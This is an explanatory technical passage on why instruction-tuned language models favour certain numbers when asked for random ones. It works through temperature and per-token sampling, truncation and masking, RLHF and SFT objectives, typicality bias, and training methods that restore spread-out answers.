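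Varying the prompt worked much better than raising the temperature. When the team randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description, the mean TV on the same 13 questions fell from 0.481 to 0.374. In a test with repeated calls, these changes raised the entropy of each simulated person's answers by 0.417 nats, while a temperature of 1.5 raised it by 0.069. A different prompt can change which answer has the highest logit, so varying the prompt over many calls can produce answers that a higher temperature would almost never produce.

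### Answers that take more than one token

Some models write a number such as 17 as two tokens, "1" and "7", and the sampler applies the temperature to each token separately. So we can't find the probability of 17 at a new temperature by raising its old probability to the power $1/T$. Ansari recalculated the distribution at every token position for each decoding setting.

The difference can be large. Suppose a model writes its answer one digit at a time, and the first digit is "1" with probability 0.6 or "2" with probability 0.4. After "1", it picks any of the ten digits with equal probability, so each number from 10 to 19 has a probability of 0.06. After "2", it always writes "3", so 23 is the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.40.

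At $T = 0.1$, the ratio of the probability of "1" to that of "2" grows from 1.5 to $1.5^{10}$, about 58. The probability of 23 falls to 0.017, and that of each number from 10 to 19 rises to 0.098. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens at either position, but the most likely complete answer becomes the least likely. The lower temperature also raises the entropy of the answers from 2.05 to 2.35 nats. If the sampler applied the temperature to complete answers instead, 23 would have nearly all the probability.

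Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the usual method of applying temperature token by token "myopic". *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives a two-token example in which the entropy of the whole sequence falls, rises and falls again as the temperature changes steadily in one direction. Applying the temperature to the whole sequence avoids this, but it is impractical for long text because there are too many possible sequences to sum over. Shih and colleagues instead fine-tune a model to approximate the result. For a number from 1 to 30, a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the probability of all 30 answers.

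Temperature also changes the probability of stopping, which can ruin an answer the model has already written correctly. Suppose a model stops after "17" with a probability of 0.98 at $T = 1$. If the remaining 0.02 is on one other token, the probability of stopping at $T = 2$ is 0.875. If the 0.02 is spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, the probability of stopping falls to 0.07, and nearly every reply continues past the number.

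In Baldelli and colleagues' experiment, the error of Llama 3.2 3B reached about $3 \times 10^{10}$ at $T = 1.5$ because a few of its answers were enormous numbers. Such numbers can be valid draws from a distribution with no upper limit, and the model may have produced them because it was less likely to stop adding digits.

### Low temperatures and near-ties

Lowering the temperature makes any uneven distribution more uneven, including a base model's. Suppose a base model is asked for a number from 1 to 30 and makes one number 1.5 times as likely as each of the others. That number has a probability of 1.5/30.5, or about 5%, at $T = 1$. Its probability rises to about 6% at $T = 0.7$, 12% at $T = 0.3$, and 67% at $T = 0.1$, and greedy decoding would always choose it.

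The base models' advantage over tuned ones therefore depends on sampling near $T = 1$. Lowering the temperature to 0.7, a common setting, makes a near-uniform base model only slightly less random, but it has a larger effect on a model with more uneven probabilities. When Ansari asked the tuned Qwen3-0.6B for a number from 1 to 30 in an open chat, the model's most likely number had 0.358 of the probability on valid answers at $T = 1$ and 0.579 at $T = 0.7$.

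Ansari calculated each model's answer distribution under greedy decoding and 28 other settings, which combined seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2 with four truncation options. These were no truncation, top-p of 0.95, top-p of 0.9, and top-k of 40, which keeps only the 40 most likely tokens. At $T = 1$, for the range from 1 to 30, a top-p of 0.95 increased the TV from uniform by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082. The median gap between base and tuned models was 0.482, far too large for truncation to explain, so turning truncation off won't fix a tuned model's concentration either.

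Truncation mattered more at a lower temperature. At $T = 0.7$, a top-p of 0.95 raised the probability of Qwen3-0.6B's most likely number from 0.579 to 0.799 on the PC with an Nvidia graphics card and left only five of the 30 numbers possible. On the Mac, the same setting raised it from 0.581 to 0.683 and left 11. The two machines had almost the same distribution before truncation, but small rounding differences determined which numbers fell just inside the cut-off.

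Rounding can also change the top answer when two answers are nearly tied. If it adds 0.1 to one of two equal logits, the probabilities change from 50/50 to about 52/48 at $T = 1$ but to 73/27 at $T = 0.1$. Greedy decoding always picks the higher logit. In Ansari's tests, the two machines had the same top answer in 93.2% of cases at $T = 0.1$ and in 97.8% at $T = 0.8$. Under greedy decoding, their answers matched in 117 of 125 cases. Where they differed, the two distributions could be completely different, with a TV of 1. A low temperature therefore makes a model repeat its answers but doesn't guarantee the same answer on another machine.

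### Sampling only from the allowed answers

For models whose probabilities are available, Ansari proposes discarding everything except the valid answers, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1, and sampling from the result. This technique, often called masking, prevents preambles, refusals and numbers outside the range.

Masking invalid answers does not reduce concentration, because the total variation (TV) values in Ansari's study already describe the distribution rescaled over the valid answers. After masking, the tuned Gemma 3 4B would still answer 17 almost every time. Masking helps most when a model spreads probability well across the valid answers but seldom gives one, as the base Mistral 7B did.

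Masking also solves the problem of unwanted tokens, so a user could combine it with a very high temperature, which makes the allowed answers approach equal odds. This works as long as the sampler treats each complete number as one option. If it masks and samples one digit at a time, the result is very uneven. For a range from 1 to 30, all nine possible first digits become equally likely. The answer 5 gets a probability of 1/9, because no valid number continues from it. The answer 17 gets only 1/99, because after "1" there are ten possible second digits and the option to stop. The TV from uniform is 0.51, about the same as the 0.520 that Ansari measured for the tuned OLMo 2 7B without this treatment.

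Even when raising the temperature makes the answers equally likely, the equal odds come entirely from the sampler, not from the model's preferences. An ordinary random number generator would give the same result with much less computation.

Masking with a very high temperature gives 50/50 even when the prompt asks for 70/30. A moderate temperature could produce 70/30 if the model already favours the right option, but someone would have to measure the logit gap for that exact prompt and calculate the temperature from the odds they want. They could instead use those odds directly with a random number generator.

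For requests where the model has to work out the probabilities itself, Jang and colleagues tested a more practical method, in which GPT-4o wrote down the probability of each option and ordinary code drew the answers from those probabilities. The mean total variation distance over their five targets was 0.03, far lower than when GPT-4o chose each answer itself.

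## Why training concentrates the probability

A model trained only to predict text does best when its probabilities match the frequencies in that text, while a model trained on rewards for single answers does best when it always gives the highest-scoring answer. Reward-based training can therefore concentrate probability, but this does not explain why it would do so for random numbers, since no number should score better than another.

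### Copying frequencies and maximising reward

Take an invented body of text in which a request for a random number from 1 to 10 gets the answer 7 in 28% of cases, about as often as people chose it in surveys, and each of the other nine numbers in 8%. If $q(x)$ is the share of answer $x$ in the text and $p(x)$ is the model's probability for it, the average prediction loss is

$$L = -\sum_x q(x) \ln p(x)$$

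Reward-based training instead tries to raise the average reward,

$$J = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for answer $x$. The table shows both quantities for a model that gives 7 a certain probability and splits the rest evenly. The reward is 0.5 for answering 7 and 0 for any other number.

| Probability of 7 | Prediction loss (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.05 |
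| 28% | 2.17 | 0.14 |
| 94% | 3.62 | 0.47 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives 7 a probability of 28%, and it grows without limit as the probability of any answer that occurs in the text approaches zero. The average reward is linear in the probabilities, so it rises by the same amount with each percentage point that moves to 7, all the way to 100%.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that when the objective is only to maximise reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the top-scoring texts if several tie. Better exploration or a more accurate reward would not prevent this. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two replies, one preferred by 51% of human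 raters and the other by 49%. A reward model that captures this split perfectly gives the first reply a slightly higher reward, so a language model that maximises the reward never gives the second.

### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

Developers who use RLHF usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities, $p_0$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(p(x)/p_0(x))$ over the model's own answers, multiplied by a strength $\beta$:

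$$J_\beta = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x) - \beta \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot change the total, so $r(x) - \beta \ln(p(x)/p_0(x))$ has to be equal for all answers. Solving for $p(x)$ gives

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{\sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Suppose the starting model gives each of the ten numbers a probability of 10%, the reward for 7 is 0.5 higher than for the rest, and β is 0.1. The factor for 7 is $e^5$, about 148, and the factor for every other number is 1. The optimum gives 7 a probability of 148/(148 + 9), or 94%. Always answering 7 would get the full 0.5 minus a penalty of 0.230, or 0.270. The optimum gets 0.276, so leaving some probability on the other nine numbers improves the result by only 0.006.

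A reward edge of 0.5 isn't large. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers $x$ to $y$ is $e^{r(x)}/(e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)})$. An edge of 0.5 means raters prefer 7 to another number 62% of the time, and an edge of 0.04 corresponds to the 51% in the example from Xiao and colleagues. The next table gives the optimal probability of 7 for both edges, again starting from equal probabilities.

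| Penalty strength β | Raters prefer 7 in 51% of pairs | Raters prefer 7 in 62% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 94% |
| 0.02 | 45% | over 99.99% |

With a weak penalty, a preference that a small survey could barely detect is enough to give 7 almost half the probability. Real projects use values across this range. Xiao and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used 0.02. But projects scale their rewards differently, so the same β can be a strong penalty in one and a weak penalty in another.

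The penalty also preserves any concentration already in the starting model, which is usually the SFT model rather than the base model. If SFT has made 7 ninety-nine times as likely as 3 and the raters have no preference between them, the optimum keeps that ratio. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the starting model's near-certainty overrides an almost even split among raters. They found near-certain starting probabilities for many pairs of replies from Llama 2 7B, and suspect that differences in length are the cause, because a longer reply is usually far less probable. Numbers are all short, so length matters little for them.

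Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the optimal probabilities match the raters' preferences. In the 62% example, 7 would get 15%. The plain version has the known drawback of also spreading probability over meaningless text, and a small model trained this way produced nearly unreadable text. So the team had to limit the bonus to replies that were already reasonably likely under the starting model.

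### When no answer scores higher

If all ten numbers earn the same reward, the factors $e^{r/\beta}$ cancel and the penalised optimum is the starting distribution. A near-uniform base model should then stay near-uniform. So the objective can explain a collapse only if one number earns a higher reward than the others. Otherwise the collapse must come from how the optimisation runs or from the effects of training on other prompts.

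The optimisation method offers few possible explanations for the concentration. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of replies, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward. If every reply scores the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Arabi and colleagues found that this subtraction can add a small push towards concentration, weighted by one over the group size. The push arises with their reward, which depends on the other replies in the group. A fixed reward for each answer produces no such push on average. With their reward and groups of 64, the push moves the optimum by a total variation distance of at most 0.016.

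Chance may also concentrate the probability. Without the subtraction, a constant positive reward would raise the probability of whichever number the model sampled. These increases cancel out on average but need not in a single training run, and a number that has become rare is seldom sampled, so its probability has few chances to rise again. Nobody seems to have measured how much this contributes to models' preference for certain numbers.

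### Scaling up the logits

In the 2022 discussion, Paul Christiano suggested that tuning works roughly like scaling up the logits. On this view, the habit of concentrating probability carries over from other prompts, where the answer a model would give at temperature 0 is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. The habit is good for factual questions, since a model that is 80% sure of something should answer "probably" every time, rather than yes in eight replies out of ten and no in the other two. Scaled-up logits would sharpen the answers to every prompt, including requests for random numbers. Christiano thought this explanation was incomplete, since tuned models avoid some of the faults of greedy decoding.

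Multiplying every logit by 5 is the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.2, so it can't change which token is most likely. But the most likely number from 1 to 30 differed between the base and instruction-tuned models in 12 of the 15 pairs that Ansari measured, which seems to clearly refute the idea that training only scales the logits.

A change in a model's favourite answer is weaker evidence than it looks that training did more than scale the logits, because some models write numbers one digit at a time. Qwen and Gemma, which supply ten of the 15 pairs, split 17 into "1" and "7". In an even distribution over 1 to 30, eleven answers begin with "1" and only one begins with "5", so "1" is eleven times as likely as the first token. Multiplying the logits by 4 raises that ratio to the fourth power, or 14,641. This leaves almost no probability on an answer like 5, even if it was the base model's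 favourite. Gemma 3 4B's move from 5 to 17 could therefore come from scaling alone.

Other pairs are harder to explain by scaling. Qwen3-1.7B's favourite moved from 17 to 15 and Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 17 to 14. All these numbers start with "1", so scaling should have kept the base model's preferred second digit. Llama 3's vocabulary has a single token for every number in the range, and all three Llama pairs changed their favourite. Prompt differences could still explain these changes, because the base and tuned models received different prompts and a base model's favourite depends a good deal on the prompt. The Llama pairs are also weaker evidence than the two Qwen pairs because two of the three Llama base models were nearly uniform.

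Scaling the logits fits the favourite numbers that base and tuned models share at the two shortest ranges, and the avoidance of endpoints. For the range 1 to 30, multiplying the logits by 8 would lower the base models' ratio for the number 1 from 0.32 to about 0.0001, close to the tuned models' ratio.

A broader measurement shows that tuning sharpens probabilities well beyond number requests. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor,

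$$B = e^{H/N}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole reply and $N$ is its length in tokens. It is the number of equally likely next tokens that would produce the same average uncertainty. An average of 2.48 nats per token gives a branching factor of 12, and 0.18 nats gives 1.2.

One study sampled 50 replies per prompt from base and tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, on tasks that included news writing, stories and exam questions. Tuning cut the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, to between a half and a fifth of its base-model value. At the start of the reply, the drop could be as large as from 12 to 1.2. A short answer such as a number would come at the start, but tuned models also use stock openings there, so the drop need not mean that the model's answers are less varied.

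Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the stock openings may even cause the concentration, because tuning steers a model towards tokens such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce. When they gave base models a short opening in the style of a tuned model, the branching factor fell quickly. This fits Samanta and colleagues' finding that a base model's number preferences change with the opening words. But an opening phrase can't be the whole cause for numbers, because Ansari's tuned models stayed just as concentrated when the reply already began with "Answer: " and the number had to come next. The tasks that Yang and colleagues describe don't include picking a random number, and the branching factor doesn't show which answers gain probability.

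### A labeller who has to write one number

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has described the problem from the position of a labeller, a person who writes example replies for a model to learn from. If the prompt is "give me a random number between 1 and 10", the labeller can write 7, which is a good reply, but a single example can't show that each number should come up one time in ten.

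Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the prediction loss, so it trains the model to match the frequencies of the answers in its examples. If the only example answers 7, the loss falls from 2.30 nats when the model gives 7 a probability of 10% to 0.01 nats when it gives 99%. If a thousand examples came from labellers who each rolled a fair ten-sided die, the loss would be lowest when the model gave each number a probability of about 10%. Karpathy noted that the same problem affects any prompt with more than one good answer.

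This explains how tuning could teach a favourite that the base model didn't have, something scaling can't do. It also fits the evidence that models, including text-davinci-002, the tuned Mistral 7B and the first tuned checkpoint of OLMo 2, concentrate their probability after SFT alone. The favourite could differ between models because developers use different examples.

Copying people's choices would not be enough to explain this concentration. If labellers answered as people do in surveys, the model would learn to say 7 about 28% of the time. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o said 7 in 97% of 200 calls for a number from 1 to 10. Imitation can still produce such a high figure if the tuning data contains very few of these requests, or if the replies were written by another model that almost always gives the same number. Developers do use other models to write tuning examples, so a preference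 for one number could pass from one model to the next. Retraining a model with these examples removed or replaced by dice rolls would show whether they matter, which counting the numbers in public tuning data would not.

SFT can widen a model's range of answers as well as narrow it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction depends on the model and the dataset, and that SFT can bring a model's diversity towards the target from above or below. We'd expect this from a loss that trains the model to match the frequencies in its data.

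One remedy proposed in the online discussion of mode collapse is to put the labeller's ID number before each training example. The model would be trained on examples in which labeller 12 answers 3 and labeller 40 answers 8, and could learn that labellers differ. A user would then ask for the answer of a labeller who doesn't exist, for whom the model would have no memorised answer. I know of no experiment that has tried this with random numbers.

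### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference data could also supply the missing reward edge. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) argues that raters favour text that looks typical, even when it is no better, and calls this typicality bias. The paper models the reward as the true quality of a reply plus a bonus for being likely under a base model:

$$r(x) = r_{\text{true}}(x) + \alpha \ln p_0(x)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for the penalised optimum gives

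$$p(x) \propto p_0(x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x)/\beta}$$

If all the answers are equally good, the last factor cancels, leaving the starting distribution raised to a power above 1. This is the same as sampling from the starting distribution at a lower temperature. A tiny bias in that distribution can therefore determine which of the equally good answers the model favors.

The paper estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. It takes 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checks whether the more typical reply was rated more helpful. The estimate is 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality is measured by likelihood under Llama 3.1 405B Base, and 0.65 ± 0.07 under GLM 4.5 Base.

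With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7. A starting model that gives 7 a probability of 15% and the other numbers 9.4% each would give 7 about 71% after training. With β at 1, it would give 7 only 19%. These figures are illustrations, since the result depends on how the reward model scales its scores.

The theory has two problems when applied to random numbers. It predicts that a tuned model will keep its base model's favourite, so the changed favourites are evidence against it, much as they are against logit scaling. It is also unclear whether raters prefer a typical number when the request is for a random one. HelpSteer's ratings are of ordinary replies, where familiar wording may be easier to read. In the human data that Ansari cites, 27.7% of people asked for a number in the twenties chose 27, but only 15.5% of those asked for one in the seventies chose 77. The psychologists who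 ran that study thought 77 looked too obvious.

Typicality bias can't act directly on a model that has had no preference training, but it could still affect the model through the choice of training examples. For instance, the developers of text-davinci-002 trained it on outputs that raters had given top marks. Researchers could test for typicality bias on numbers by asking raters to choose between replies that differ only in the number, then comparing their choices with the base model's probabilities.

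### Training the spread back in

Further tuning can undo the collapse, so instruction tuning need not end in it. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, trained three tuned models with the ordinary prediction loss, weighted by the target probability of each answer. For a number from 1 to 10, the entropy of their answers rose from between 1.07 and 1.88 nats to at least 2.28, close to the 2.30 of an even choice. Baldelli and colleagues brought models closer to stated distributions with two versions of training. One used the full target probabilities, and the other used answers drawn at random from the target. Both typically cut the error on unseen distributions by a factor of two to four, though arithmetic scores often fell. The prediction loss used in SFT therefore does not prevent spread-out answers, and the choice of training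 examples matters a great deal.

Reward-based training can do the same if the reward for an answer depends on how often the model gives it. Arabi and colleagues reward each reply with twice the gap between the target probability of its answer and that answer's share of the other replies in the group. If the targets for 7 and 4 are both 10%, a 7 gets a reward of −1.0 when 60% of the other replies say 7, and a 4 gets +0.16 when 2% of them say 4. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way and tested it on five kinds of distribution unseen in training. Its median total variation distance from the target, after subtracting what a perfect sampler would score, fell from 0.589 to 0.376, and its scores on general knowledge and following instructions barely changed. Training the same model with the prediction loss reduced the distance to 0.406, but lowered its scores by 10 points on the knowledge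 test and 23 on the instruction test.
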